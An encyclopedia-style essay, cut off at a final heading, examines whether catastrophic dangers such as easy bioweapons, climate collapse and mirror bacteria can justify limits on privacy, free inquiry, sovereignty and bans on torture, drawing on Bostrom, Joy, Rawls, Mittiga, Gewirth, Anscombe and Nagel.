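# Whether catastrophic danger can justify limits on values held to be absolute

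## What does it mean to hold a value absolute, and which values are at issue?

Moral and political traditions treat certain values as non-negotiable. The ban on torture is one, and many people say the same of privacy, free inquiry and national self-government. Since about 2000 several writers, among them the computer scientist Bill Joy, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the political theorist Ross Mittiga, have argued that new dangers could grow large enough to require limits on some of these values. A limit here means any measure that restricts a protected value, whether partly or fully, temporarily or permanently. Critics answer that no gain in safety could make certain acts right, or that the limits would not make people safer. The dispute spans ethics, political philosophy and law, and much of it depends on what people mean when they call a value absolute.

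Suppose that anybody with basic training in biology could make a pathogen able to kill millions. The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States killed five people and infected 17. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reports that investigators concluded the perpetrator had highly sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to grow, dry and store very pure spores. In the imagined case, an attacker would need far less equipment and skill. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), doubts that threats of punishment would be enough in such a world, since more than one person in a million may be impossible to deter. In a population of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people. To stop them all, a state would have to watch everyone. Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, worn around everyone's neck. Software interprets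 the feed in real time and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output.

Bostrom does not recommend the tag. The paper claims only that a general ability to withstand dangers of this kind would require a system of this kind. It almost entirely sets aside the system's drawbacks, and Bostrom told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that it "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". A citizen who refuses the tag because privacy is sacrosanct could be following an unbreakable rule, ranking privacy above other values, or refusing to discuss the trade at all.

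### Three senses of "sacrosanct"

A rule is absolute if no consequence, however bad, overrides it. The philosopher Alan Gewirth defended one such rule in 1981, that innocent people have a right not to become the intended victims of a homicidal project. Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022), a page of course notes, sets out the test case. Terrorists will blow up a city unless a man named Abrams tortures his own mother to death. Gewirth holds that Abrams must refuse, even though thousands of people will die.

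An absolute rule may still have exceptions written into it. The right to life, for example, may not protect someone who is about to kill another person. A rule against torture "unless a catastrophe threatens" would also hold without fail, but it would settle nothing, so Gewirth disallows exceptions of that sort. (The course notes acknowledge uncertainty about exactly what separates the allowed exceptions from the others.) Some philosophers, known as specificationists, write exceptions into every right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights explains that they take the right to protest to be a right to protest unless the protest would spread a deadly disease, and so on through a long list. The right is absolute in the cases the exceptions don't cover. Joel Feinberg and Judith Jarvis Thomson objected that nobody could ever write out the list, and that a right defined this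 way is only a conclusion about who should prevail in a dispute, when people want to use rights as premises for reaching one. A constitution that guaranteed privacy "except where public safety requires otherwise" would face the same complaint.

The citizen may instead mean that privacy ranks above all other goods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, James Griffin called the extreme form of this ranking "trumping", where even the smallest amount of one value is worth more than any amount of the other. In a milder form, which he called "discontinuity", enough of the higher value is worth more than any amount of the lower.

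John Rawls gave the best-known political version. He put the principles of justice in what he called lexical order, in which a later principle does not come into play until the earlier ones are satisfied or do not apply (quoted in Whitfield, *The Priority of Liberty*). Basic liberties come first, and a state may restrict them only for the sake of liberty, a rule that Taylor's *Rawls's Defense of the Priority of Liberty* cites from Rawls's 1971 theory. For example, a government may not take political rights away from a social group because the group would use them to block policies for economic growth.

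In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls (1981) writes that the basic liberties have "absolute weight" against the public good, and a page later that none of them is absolute. These statements are compatible because the liberties conflict with one another, so each must sometimes give way, but only to another liberty. Unlike an unbreakable rule, this position allows a liberty to be restricted to protect other liberties, for example if an epidemic would otherwise bring down courts and elections. Rawls also requires the priority only under "reasonably favorable conditions", in which a society with the political will could establish the liberties and let people exercise them fully. A catastrophe that had already wrecked a country's institutions would presumably end those conditions. It is much less clear whether the threat of one would.

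Finally, the citizen may refuse to discuss the exchange. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as so significant that it rules out comparison or trade-off with ordinary goods. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of a person who is offered a large sum of money to leave a spouse for a month. The usual response is indignation. In Raz's view, refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. He does not explain the indignation by saying that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason, which he denies.

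In practice, a person can hold one of these attitudes without another. Gewirth thinks the torture of Abrams's mother would be absolutely wrong, yet he calmly discusses the consequences of refusing. A minister may publicly declare that privacy must never be traded away and then sign a surveillance order. Tetlock and colleagues note in a footnote that a community's declared policy on a sacred value is an expressed preference, which its members' actual choices may contradict. Psychologists have since studied how people behave when pressed to trade off a sacred value. Their findings bear on what people will accept, but they don't settle whether the trade would be wrong.

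### Weight, override and catastrophe

A value that is not absolute can still be very strong. Philosophers call a consideration pro tanto if it has real weight but other reasons can outweigh it. In a passage reproduced by the online course provider Sophia, Shelly Kagan prefers this term to W. D. Ross's older "prima facie", which suggests something that looks like a reason until one inspects it. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend at a café might pass a burning house with a child inside. If saving the child only requires breaking the promise, they ought to do it, but the promise is still a reason to go to the café.

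The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* applies the same idea to killing. Killing one innocent person to save two strangers is presumably wrong, because the right to life outweighs the benefit, but killing one to save a billion is presumably permissible. Gewirth would reject the second judgment, but anyone who accepts both treats the right to life as a pro tanto right with very great weight.

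To override a constraint is to act permissibly against it while it still applies. Thomson distinguishes violating a right, which is breaching it wrongly, from infringing it, which is breaching it with sufficient justification. In her example, John is starving and eats a neighbour's pie. He may have been entitled to eat it, but he owes the neighbour an apology, and compensation if he can afford it. *On the Rightful Deprivation of Rights* extends the point to public law, where the holder of a right has lost something even if the state was justified in restricting it. Thomson argues that specificationists cannot account for what is lost or owed in such cases, because on their theory the neighbour's right never covered the pie. If the state overrides a right to privacy by imposing the freedom tag, it may owe something to the people it watches, whereas it would owe them nothing on that account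 if the right never extended that far.

Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death, the destruction of a society or human extinction. These harms differ greatly in size. Gewirth's example involves thousands of victims in one city, while Bostrom sets the threshold for "civilizational devastation" at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He deliberately sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when harm becomes bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. That choice is not quite neutral, because it treats the objections as pro tanto, meaning that enough harm can outweigh them, and an absolutist about any of them would not grant this at the start.

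### Consequentialism and deontology

Consequentialists hold that the right choice is the one that brings about the best state of affairs, though they disagree over what makes a state of affairs good (pleasure, satisfied desires, a fair distribution). On this view, a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for the organs ought to do it, if nothing else of importance follows.

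Deontologists hold that some choices are wrong even when they would produce more good than the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes familiar versions in which a person may not kill an innocent even to prevent several similar killings by others. Such a prohibition is a constraint, a moral rule against doing something to a person even for a good end.

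Not all deontologists are absolutists. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, note that Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally forbidden the intentional killing of an innocent person in all circumstances, while other deontologists let constraints give way when nothing else would avert a catastrophe. Consequentialists can also give rights great weight. John Stuart Mill wanted society to defend individual rights because doing so would bring the greatest benefit overall, and he wrote that all mankind would have no more justification for silencing one dissenter than the dissenter would have for silencing mankind. Many consequentialists assess rules instead of single acts, and they can defend a near-total ban on torture because general obedience to it has the best results. They may disagree with the absolutist only in the rare case where breaking the rule really would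 do more good.

### Four kinds of value

Besides the pathogen case, Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Together, these scenarios threaten almost every value that people call sacrosanct. These values fall into four kinds.

Four kinds of values are at issue. The first is bans on acts against persons, chiefly torture and killing the innocent. In the nuclear story, police execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. The second is civil liberties: privacy, speech, movement and fair trial. The freedom tag affects privacy. The right to a fair trial would also be threatened if, as Bostrom predicts, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter after a few great cities were destroyed. The third is freedom of inquiry and open knowledge, which would suffer if a government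 closed every university physics department and could not tell the public why. The fourth is national sovereignty, along with the self-government that depends on it, which would shrink under a world authority strong enough to hold states to their agreements.

Values differ in whether limits on them can be partial or reversed. A state can limit privacy by degrees, watching laboratories but not bedrooms, and it can later take the cameras down, though it cannot make an official forget what they showed. A killing can be neither partial nor undone. Prison lies in between, because the state can release and compensate an innocent prisoner but cannot return the years. With knowledge, publishing is often the irreversible step, because a journal can publish next year what it holds back today, but nobody can recall a dangerous recipe once it is out.

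Constraints and liberties also differ in structure. A constraint concerns what one agent does to one person. Abrams's duty is to his mother, and he cannot discharge it by arranging for fewer mothers to die elsewhere. A liberty protects individuals too, but it is also an institution that many people share and legislators design. Rawls therefore distinguishes regulating a liberty from restricting it. A debate needs rules of order because not everyone can speak at once, and these rules regulate speech without restricting what anyone may argue. Regulation must preserve each liberty's "central range of application", the part that citizens need to develop and use their moral powers. A licence for DNA synthesis machines could plausibly count as regulation of research, but a ban on discussing whether the licensing scheme is just could not count as regulation.

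Rawls's 1981 list of basic liberties does not name privacy or scientific research. Both would have to fall under broader headings, such as the integrity of the person or freedom of thought. Rawls advises keeping the list short, because every addition risks weakening the protection of the most essential liberties. If he is right, calling all four kinds of value equally untouchable may weaken the protection of each.

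### How far a limit goes

Limits on the same value can differ greatly in extent, and some are only partial. Bostrom's tag blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces until an investigation requires them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)* raises the possibility of going further by having AI systems do the monitoring and then wiping their memories. A narrower measure would require background checks and monitoring only for staff in certain biology laboratories, so most people would be unaffected.

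Those staff could also consent, at least in the sense that they chose the work knowing its terms. Consent can change the moral character of an act. For deontologists who ground constraints in a right against being used as a means, the wrong lies in using someone who has not agreed to it. A vote in parliament can give a surveillance law democratic authority, but it is weaker than individual consent, because the citizens who voted against the law did not agree to wear a tag.

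A limit may also end on a set date, last until a danger passes, or be permanent. Duration matters a great deal for limits on liberties but very little for some acts against persons. Torture lasting ten minutes is still torture, and treaties that let states suspend many rights in an emergency do not permit it even briefly.

The freedom tag is a partial limit, if one counts the blurring. It is not consensual, since nobody may refuse it. Whether it could be temporary depends on the danger. In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability opens when someone discovers an easy means of destruction and closes when an affordable defence arrives. If no defence is possible and the knowledge survives, the vulnerability is permanent, and a limit meant to contain it would have to be permanent too.

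## Why might a new danger change what may be done?

Free inquiry and privacy gained their protected standing when one person with a laboratory, or behind a locked door, could do only limited harm. A society could leave people alone, suffer the occasional poisoner or bomb-maker, and carry on. Several writers think this is ceasing to be true, and that some protected values must give ground as a result. Their argument, set out in premises, is as follows:

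1. A value earned its protected standing in circumstances where a society could honour it fully and survive.
2. Those circumstances have changed, or soon will, so that honouring the value fully now risks catastrophe.
3. No milder measure would reduce the danger enough.
4. Society may therefore limit the value, as far as the danger requires.

Premise 1 describes how a value came to be protected, but a rule can outlive the reasons people first had for it. The conclusion follows only if survivability was a condition of the protection, so that the protection weakens when the condition fails. Garrett Hardin assumed something similar in 1968, when he argued for coercive limits on births. The assumption is plausible only for some values. Universities won the freedom to study what they like partly because the results did far more good than harm, and a discovery that reversed the balance would weaken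 the case for that freedom. But in Gewirth's example, Abrams's mother has a right not to be tortured to death, and nobody ever made that right depend on the city's safety.

These writers defend different parts of the argument and fear different catastrophes. The philosopher Hans Jonas defends premise 1, that inherited ethics assumed human power was limited. Joy defends premises 2 and 3 for certain kinds of knowledge. Bostrom treats premise 2 as an open question but makes the most detailed case for premise 3. Mittiga supplies the missing assumption through a theory of what makes a government legitimate, and applies it to climate change. Rawls also offers a version of that assumption, but with so many qualifications that it supports few of the limits the others discuss. Joy fears extinction, Bostrom fears a devastation of civilization that may fall short of extinction, and Mittiga fears the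 collapse of a state's ability to keep its people fed and safe.

### Jonas and Joy on dangerous knowledge

Jonas published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in German in 1979. He argued that earlier ethics dealt with acts whose effects were nearby and soon felt. It could take humanity's survival for granted because nothing anyone did could end it. Modern technology affects people across the globe and generations ahead, and its effects accumulate. Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative, to act so that the effects of one's actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. He added that when forecasts conflict and the stakes are this high, the bad forecast deserves more weight than the good one.

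In a 1976 essay on scientific freedom, Jonas applied similar reasoning to research. Scholars had claimed an unlimited right to inquire on the basis that inquiry was a kind of thought. But an experiment can be an act in the world, and society may regulate acts. This reasoning allows limits on laboratory work while leaving theory as free as before. It helps less with knowledge that is dangerous merely because people have it.

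Joy (2000), then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried about that kind of knowledge in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for Wired. Building a nuclear weapon had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large-scale activity. Joy expected genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics to remove these barriers, so that small groups or individuals could misuse them with knowledge alone. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He also feared self-replication because, unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered organism or microscopic machine that copies itself can spread from a single release.

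Joy considers two responses that would leave research unrestricted. Colonizing space would abandon most people, and the dangers might follow the colonists. Defensive "shields", he thinks, would be too slow to build and too dangerous themselves. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler, for example, had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators, but Joy objects that it could attack the biosphere itself. He concludes that the only realistic course is "relinquishment", which means limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by restricting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He is somewhat reluctant, since he calls open access to information a bedrock value. But he argues that if unlimited access puts everyone in clear danger of extinction, common sense demands that people re-examine even that value.

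Joy also admits that enforcing limits on these technologies would mean limiting privacy. Companies develop them for ordinary markets, so inspectors would have to check commercial laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale. He expects strong resistance to this loss of privacy.

Joy's case for premise 2 depended on forecasts, one of which failed. He thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, was quite likely within 20 years, but nobody had built one by 2020. His model of successful relinquishment is also weaker than he suggests. He points to the United States giving up biological weapons and to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but the Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years afterwards. The convention still has no formal verification system.

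Premise 3 can also be challenged. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had alarmed Joy, replied that giving up whole fields of technology would require a totalitarian state and would drive the work underground, away from the responsible researchers who might develop defences. He accepted narrower bans on particular lines of work. Vaccines and disease monitoring are shields that don't threaten to destroy the biosphere, yet Joy dismisses shields as a class, largely based on speculative examples.

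### Rawls's favourable conditions

Rawls gives liberty priority only under reasonably favourable conditions. These depend on a society's culture, its traditions, its skill in running institutions and its level of economic development, which need not be especially high. Political will is not one of these factors, so a prosperous democracy cannot set aside the priority of liberty simply because most of its people have tired of civil liberties.

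The proviso makes the priority of liberty depend on circumstances, as the argument from new dangers requires, but Rawls introduced it mainly for societies that cannot yet sustain equal liberties. In *A Theory of Justice*, he accepts unequal or lesser liberty in those societies only if it is needed to bring about conditions in which everyone can enjoy the full set of equal liberties. A quarantine that lets courts and elections resume could pass this test. A permanent freedom tag could pass, if at all, only if the alternative were losing those liberties altogether.

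Rawls argues that even in an emergency, a government may limit liberty of conscience only to prevent damage to public order that is reasonably certain or imminent, and it must show this with evidence and reasoning that everybody can accept. He gives political speech still stronger protection. A government may restrict it only in a constitutional crisis so severe that free institutions can no longer operate or act to preserve themselves. Rawls thought the United States had never faced such a crisis, even during the Civil War.

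Bostrom's closure of the physics departments would be hard to justify on these terms, because the government would have to keep its reasons secret and citizens could not assess the evidence. A defender of the ban would answer that demanding public proof of imminent harm assumes there will be time to act once the proof arrives. Bostrom doubts there would be, which is why he considers building surveillance systems in advance.

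### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he credits to luck rather than careful policy. Nobody can put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology.

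The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing illegal acts, including acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
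- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few people who would cause mass destruction and whom punishment cannot deter. Their number matters only when destruction becomes easy. As long as only states can build nuclear weapons, a thousand people who would like to use one are harmless. If anyone could make one at home, a few hundred such people could each destroy a city without coordinating.

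Bostrom describes other ways the world could be vulnerable. Suppose navies could easily track missile submarines, so that a nuclear power could destroy its rival's whole arsenal in a surprise attack. Each side would have a strong incentive to strike first. Or suppose the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that ordinary driving and farming added up to 15 or 20 degrees of warming. A technology could also carry a danger that its inventors had missed. In 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, because American scientists had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the reaction.

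The remedies for these cases threaten different values. Universal surveillance mainly addresses the danger from an individual with an easily made weapon. It would do little to stop two states tempted to strike first, and Bostrom thinks it could make such conflicts worse, because strong control at home has helped governments tax, conscript and spread propaganda for war. Restraining those states requires a world authority with power to bind them, which threatens national sovereignty.

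The argument for premise 3 works by ruling out alternatives. Halting technological development would mean halting invention almost everywhere, and Bostrom regards permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe. Selective delay is more promising. For example, governments could discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers while encouraging better detection of disease outbreaks. This would allow more time to prepare, but it does not solve the problem if defence remains harder than attack.

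Making people less destructive would not help much either. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from easy weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. Suppose that a thousand people would use a new weapon, and that devastation requires somewhere between one attacker and a thousand, with each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000) equally likely. Reducing the thousand to 500 prevents devastation only if it requires more than 500 attackers, and the chance of that is log₁₀(2)/3, or about 10 per cent. If both the number of willing people and the top of the range are a million, the same calculation gives about 5 per cent.

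Secrecy fails when others rediscover the idea, controls on materials fail when the materials are already widely available, and deterrence fails against people who don't mind dying. Bostrom is left with two general remedies: extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.

Bostrom calls such policing by freedom tags the "High-tech Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. The system would cost about US$140 a person a year, but he thinks it might save money overall because it would nearly eliminate many crimes. If a single attack could kill billions, every state would have to take part. Bostrom compares a state that refused because its constitution protects privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates, though he writes that the refusing state would expose the rest of the world to a far larger risk.

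Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says it gives a reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He also lists several dangers. Despots could use the system to prevent rebellion, people who felt watched might become timid and conventional, and a bad ideology that captured a world government might never lose power. He gives no overall verdict on surveillance and does not attempt a cost-benefit analysis, as a judge like Richard Posner would.

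This argument depends heavily on the word "general". Bostrom may well be right that only universal monitoring would protect against every possible black ball, including those nobody has thought of. But a government usually faces a particular danger, and a milder measure may be enough for that. Bostrom himself suggests some milder measures, such as screening laboratory staff, licensing amateur biology, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. He argues, however, that such measures cover only some scenarios, perhaps temporarily, and that the next danger may come from elsewhere. So premise 3 is much stronger for unknown dangers than for known ones. But a limit justified by an unknown danger has no obvious boundary, because nobody can say which activities are safe to leave alone.

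Safety also depends on the free movement of information, because more people can work on a defence if more people know about the threat. Bostrom records this reply in a note, along with the case of Howard Morland, who revealed secrets of the hydrogen bomb in a 1979 article for the American magazine The Progressive. Morland argued that letting a few experts declare topics off-limits protected the nuclear establishment from challenge. Even if publishing the design was unwise, a secret ban excludes some of the people who might have noticed that the ban was mistaken.

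Premise 2 can also support the opposite conclusion. Privacy gained its standing when no government could watch everyone all the time. A state that can do so cheaply is itself a new and perhaps catastrophic danger, so the change in circumstances could be a reason to protect privacy more strictly than before. Bostrom acknowledges the risk of totalitarianism and proposes technical safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to approve each use of the system. He leaves the question of whether such safeguards would work in practice to further study.

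### Mittiga's two levels of legitimacy

A government facing a catastrophe has to ask what entitles it to rule. *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (Mittiga, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of legitimacy. A government has "foundational legitimacy" if it keeps its citizens safe and will be able to go on doing so. Safety here includes access to food, water and shelter, relief after disasters, and defence against invaders. A government has "contingent legitimacy" if it uses its power in ways its citizens can accept.

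Citizens' standards for accepting a government have changed over time. Religion and royal descent once mattered most, while today many people expect elections and individual rights. Mittiga adds that even settled standards give way in emergencies, often without anyone concluding that the government has become illegitimate. Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, during the American Civil War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, democracies postponed elections, banned meetings and restricted travel.

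In ordinary times a government can satisfy both standards. When they conflict, Mittiga gives priority to safety, because rights and elections cannot last long without it. He writes that there can be "no democracy of desolation". The argument in premises lacked this assumption, which makes the authority of a right depend on conditions that a catastrophe would destroy. But drawing on the ethics of war, he suggests that authoritarian measures should be necessary, have a reasonable chance of success, and go no further than the crisis requires. A government also cannot justify such measures by pointing to a danger it creates itself. He rejects Chile's use of martial law against protesters in 2019 because the police response was the real source of the threat to the public.

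He considers Patrick Henry's demand for liberty or death on the eve of the American Revolution. He answers that Henry was objecting to power that kept an artificial peace in normal conditions, with no real emergency to justify it. This answer seems hasty, since a person might take the same view in a real emergency. A better answer is that Henry could accept death for himself, but a government that made the same choice would impose it on many people who would rather live.

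Mittiga's main case is climate change, which he argues threatens food, water and peace on a scale that may soon undermine foundational legitimacy. He also argues that little time remains to prevent the worst of it. If democratic procedures really stand in the way, he thinks a government might legitimately restrict meat, censor climate denial, bar people with close ties to polluting industries from office, or overturn referendums that rejected carbon taxes.

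Mittiga calls this a warning and denies that he is endorsing authoritarianism. He says that anyone who dislikes the conclusion has a strong reason to prevent the emergencies that would make it true, in this case by cutting emissions while ordinary politics can still do so. His later book, *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe* (2024), extends this idea by treating climate change as a threat to the conditions that make just relations between people possible. But Mittiga also says that it may already be too late to avoid the emergency. If so, his argument is more than a warning, because authoritarian measures would be permissible under it now.

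The two kinds of legitimacy may overlap. A right against arbitrary arrest protects people from violence, since a citizen whom the police can seize at will isn't safe. The philosopher Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that nobody fully enjoys a right to security if the rulers can withdraw it when they please, so some political liberty is part of security. Mittiga comes close to conceding this when he says that a legitimate government must not become the source of the terror it was meant to end. But if some rights belong to the foundation, an emergency government can't treat them as secondary.

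The free flow of information also helps keep people alive. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. Newspapers report the first deaths, and ministers who want to win the next election have to respond. A government that censored false claims about the climate might also silence accurate reports of its own failures.

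Mittiga sets aside whether authoritarian states protect the climate better, and notes some evidence that more deliberative democracies do. But the answer determines whether his necessity condition, that no other viable option remain, can be met. He cites Washington State voters' rejection of a carbon tax in 2018 as one example of democratic failure. Three years later the state's legislature passed a cap on emissions with tradable permits, and in 2024 voters refused to repeal it. A lost referendum may therefore show only that voters disliked one version of a policy.

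### Mirror life and the freedom of inquiry

"Mirror life" is the clearest current case of scientists asking for a limit on science. Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth overwhelmingly uses one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, and in July 2026 *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) reported expert estimates that it would take another 10 to 30 years.

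In December 2024, 38 scientists, by the count in CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, warned in *Science* against creating mirror organisms and published a 299-page technical report with the warning. Some of them had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal of their own research but changed their minds after studying the risks.

They worry that, because living things recognize molecules partly by shape, immune systems might fail to respond properly to a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might leave it alone. It could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and crops. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by co-hosts of a 2026 conference on the subject, says that a mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage, because it could use fewer nutrients, and that chemists could make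 mirror-image antibiotics far more easily than mirror life. But those drugs would work much less well without help from the patient's immune system.

Mirror life fits the argument's premises unusually well. Biologists were once free to pursue almost any organism they could imagine, because they couldn't build one that nature had no defence against. A mirror bacterium would copy itself, as Joy feared, and no known treatment would reliably contain it. The limit would also sacrifice little, since scientists see hardly any benefit in the organism beyond the achievement of making it. It is therefore easier to justify than limits on privacy or self-government, which would take away something people use every day.

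The case against mirror bacteria still rests on extrapolation. As The Straits Times points out, nobody can confirm that the bacteria would spread unchecked unless someone creates them. A disputed scientific claim is ordinarily a reason for more experiments, but here the decisive experiment is the one the scientists want to prevent. Jonas's advice to give more weight to the bad forecast is easiest to accept in a case like this, where so little would be lost if the alarm proved false.

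By autumn 2026 the call had produced warnings and funding rules but no binding global ban. In March, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board described the risks as extraordinarily high and recommended an international forum to work out rules. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and called for a precautionary global moratorium. Scientists and policymakers met again in Singapore on 28 and 29 September to discuss what governments should do.

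The most concrete step is the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous in certain specified ways. Under a footnote, this includes creating mirror organisms. HHS announced the policy on 28 July in *Trump Administration Releases New Government-Wide Policy to End Dangerous High-Risk Research* (2026). The policy describes work whose benefits do not outweigh its risks and rules it out "in any circumstance". The ban sounds absolute, but it rests on weighing risks against benefits, so a different balance could presumably reopen the question.

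The ban is narrower than that phrase suggests, because it controls only federal funding. The US Government acknowledges that stopping all such research by American institutions would require further legislation. A laboratory that takes no federal money could legally continue, although it might lose eligibility for grants later. Work that might be dangerous can still receive federal money if an independent body first reviews it and finds that it falls outside the ban.

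Scientists disagree much more about the research that leads towards mirror life. Mirror-image molecules make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly and the immune system largely ignores them. According to The Straits Times, more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid, including etelcalcetide, which treats overactive parathyroid glands in dialysis patients. Other biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from non-living parts. In 2026 a team at the University of Minnesota reported a cell, nicknamed SpudCell, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. Together, these two lines of research could supply most of the methods for making a mirror bacterium, though neither aims to make one. In a January 2026 essay cited by The Straits Times, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that an AI model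 more capable than any then available could considerably shorten the time needed to do so.

Ireland reports that at the end of 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a group of international experts, warned that such neighbouring research might inadvertently make it possible to build a mirror organism. A ban on all of it would sacrifice medicines to prevent an organism that nobody is known to be building. The Singapore organizers favour scrutiny that increases as a project combines more of the necessary capabilities. This is milder than a ban and probably fits the danger better, but it depends on reviewers noticing the combination when the capabilities are spread across different laboratories.

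There is a similar dispute about the wider American policy. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious disease and biosafety experts warn that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. This objection is reasonable for natural viruses, which will keep evolving whether or not anyone studies them, but much less so for mirror bacteria, which will exist only if somebody makes them.

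The US Government's ban does not cover purely computational research, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. This is close to Jonas's line between thinking and acting. An American team could use federal money to design a mirror bacterium on a computer, and the ban would apply only when the team proposed to build it.

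## Are there acts that no catastrophe could justify?

Unlike the US Government's ban on funding mirror bacteria, an absolute ban on torture would not rest on weighing risks against benefits. Philosophers who defend absolute bans usually have in mind acts against people, above all torture and killing the innocent, and seldom violations of privacy or limits on free inquiry. The catastrophes in their examples range from the loss of one city to nuclear war.

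The view's motto is "Let justice be done, though the world perish". Immanuel Kant reads it more mildly than its reputation suggests in *On the Opposition Between Morality and Politics with Respect to Perpetual Peace*, an appendix to his 1795 essay on peace. In his paraphrase, only "all the rascals in the world" perish. He takes the motto to mean that people in power must not narrow or widen anyone's rights out of sympathy or dislike. He also argues that rulers can know their duty but cannot foresee the results of their acts well enough to be guided by them. He does not expect justice to end in ruin, because he thinks evil tends to destroy itself. He writes that rights must be held sacred, whatever sacrifice this requires of "the ruling power". He does not discuss what rulers should do if respecting rights would lead to the deaths of the people they rule.

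The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe did face that case. In the 1950s she opposed Oxford's award of an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He had killed civilians as a means of making Japan surrender, and she held that this is murder whatever it achieves. In an essay of 1958 she added that anyone who thinks in advance that executing an innocent man might be an open question "shows a corrupt mind", and that she did not want to argue with such a person. (A person who wavers when actually facing the choice is, she allowed, only tempted in the normal way.)

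She had reasons for refusing to argue. A strict ban is meant to keep people from being tempted by fear or hope of consequences, and it cannot do this if they reconsider it whenever the stakes rise. She also suspected that invented cases do harm, because people who will never face the imagined emergency get used to approving of murder and then approve of similar acts in ordinary life. She gave no evidence for this psychological claim. Those who write the rules for interrogators also cannot follow her example, because they have to think about the worst cases beforehand, even if they never allow an exception.

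*War and Massacre* (Nagel, 1972), written during the Vietnam War, argues that hostile treatment of a person must be justified by something about that person. A soldier may shoot a man who is throwing grenades at him, but may not stop him by machine-gunning the man's wife and children, who threaten nobody. Nagel regards Hiroshima as the same act on a larger scale. He connects this with what one could say to the victim. A rescuer can tell someone left on a sinking ship, "You understand, I have to leave you to save the others," but nobody could say anything comparable to the people of Hiroshima.

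A utilitarian would reply that one could give the victim the justification, and that a reasonable victim would see the point. Nagel anticipates this reply. He answers that treating someone horribly puts the agent in a special relation to that person, and that the justification may have to come from within that relation instead of from benefits to the world at large. He admits that the idea needs much more development.

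### Answering for what one does

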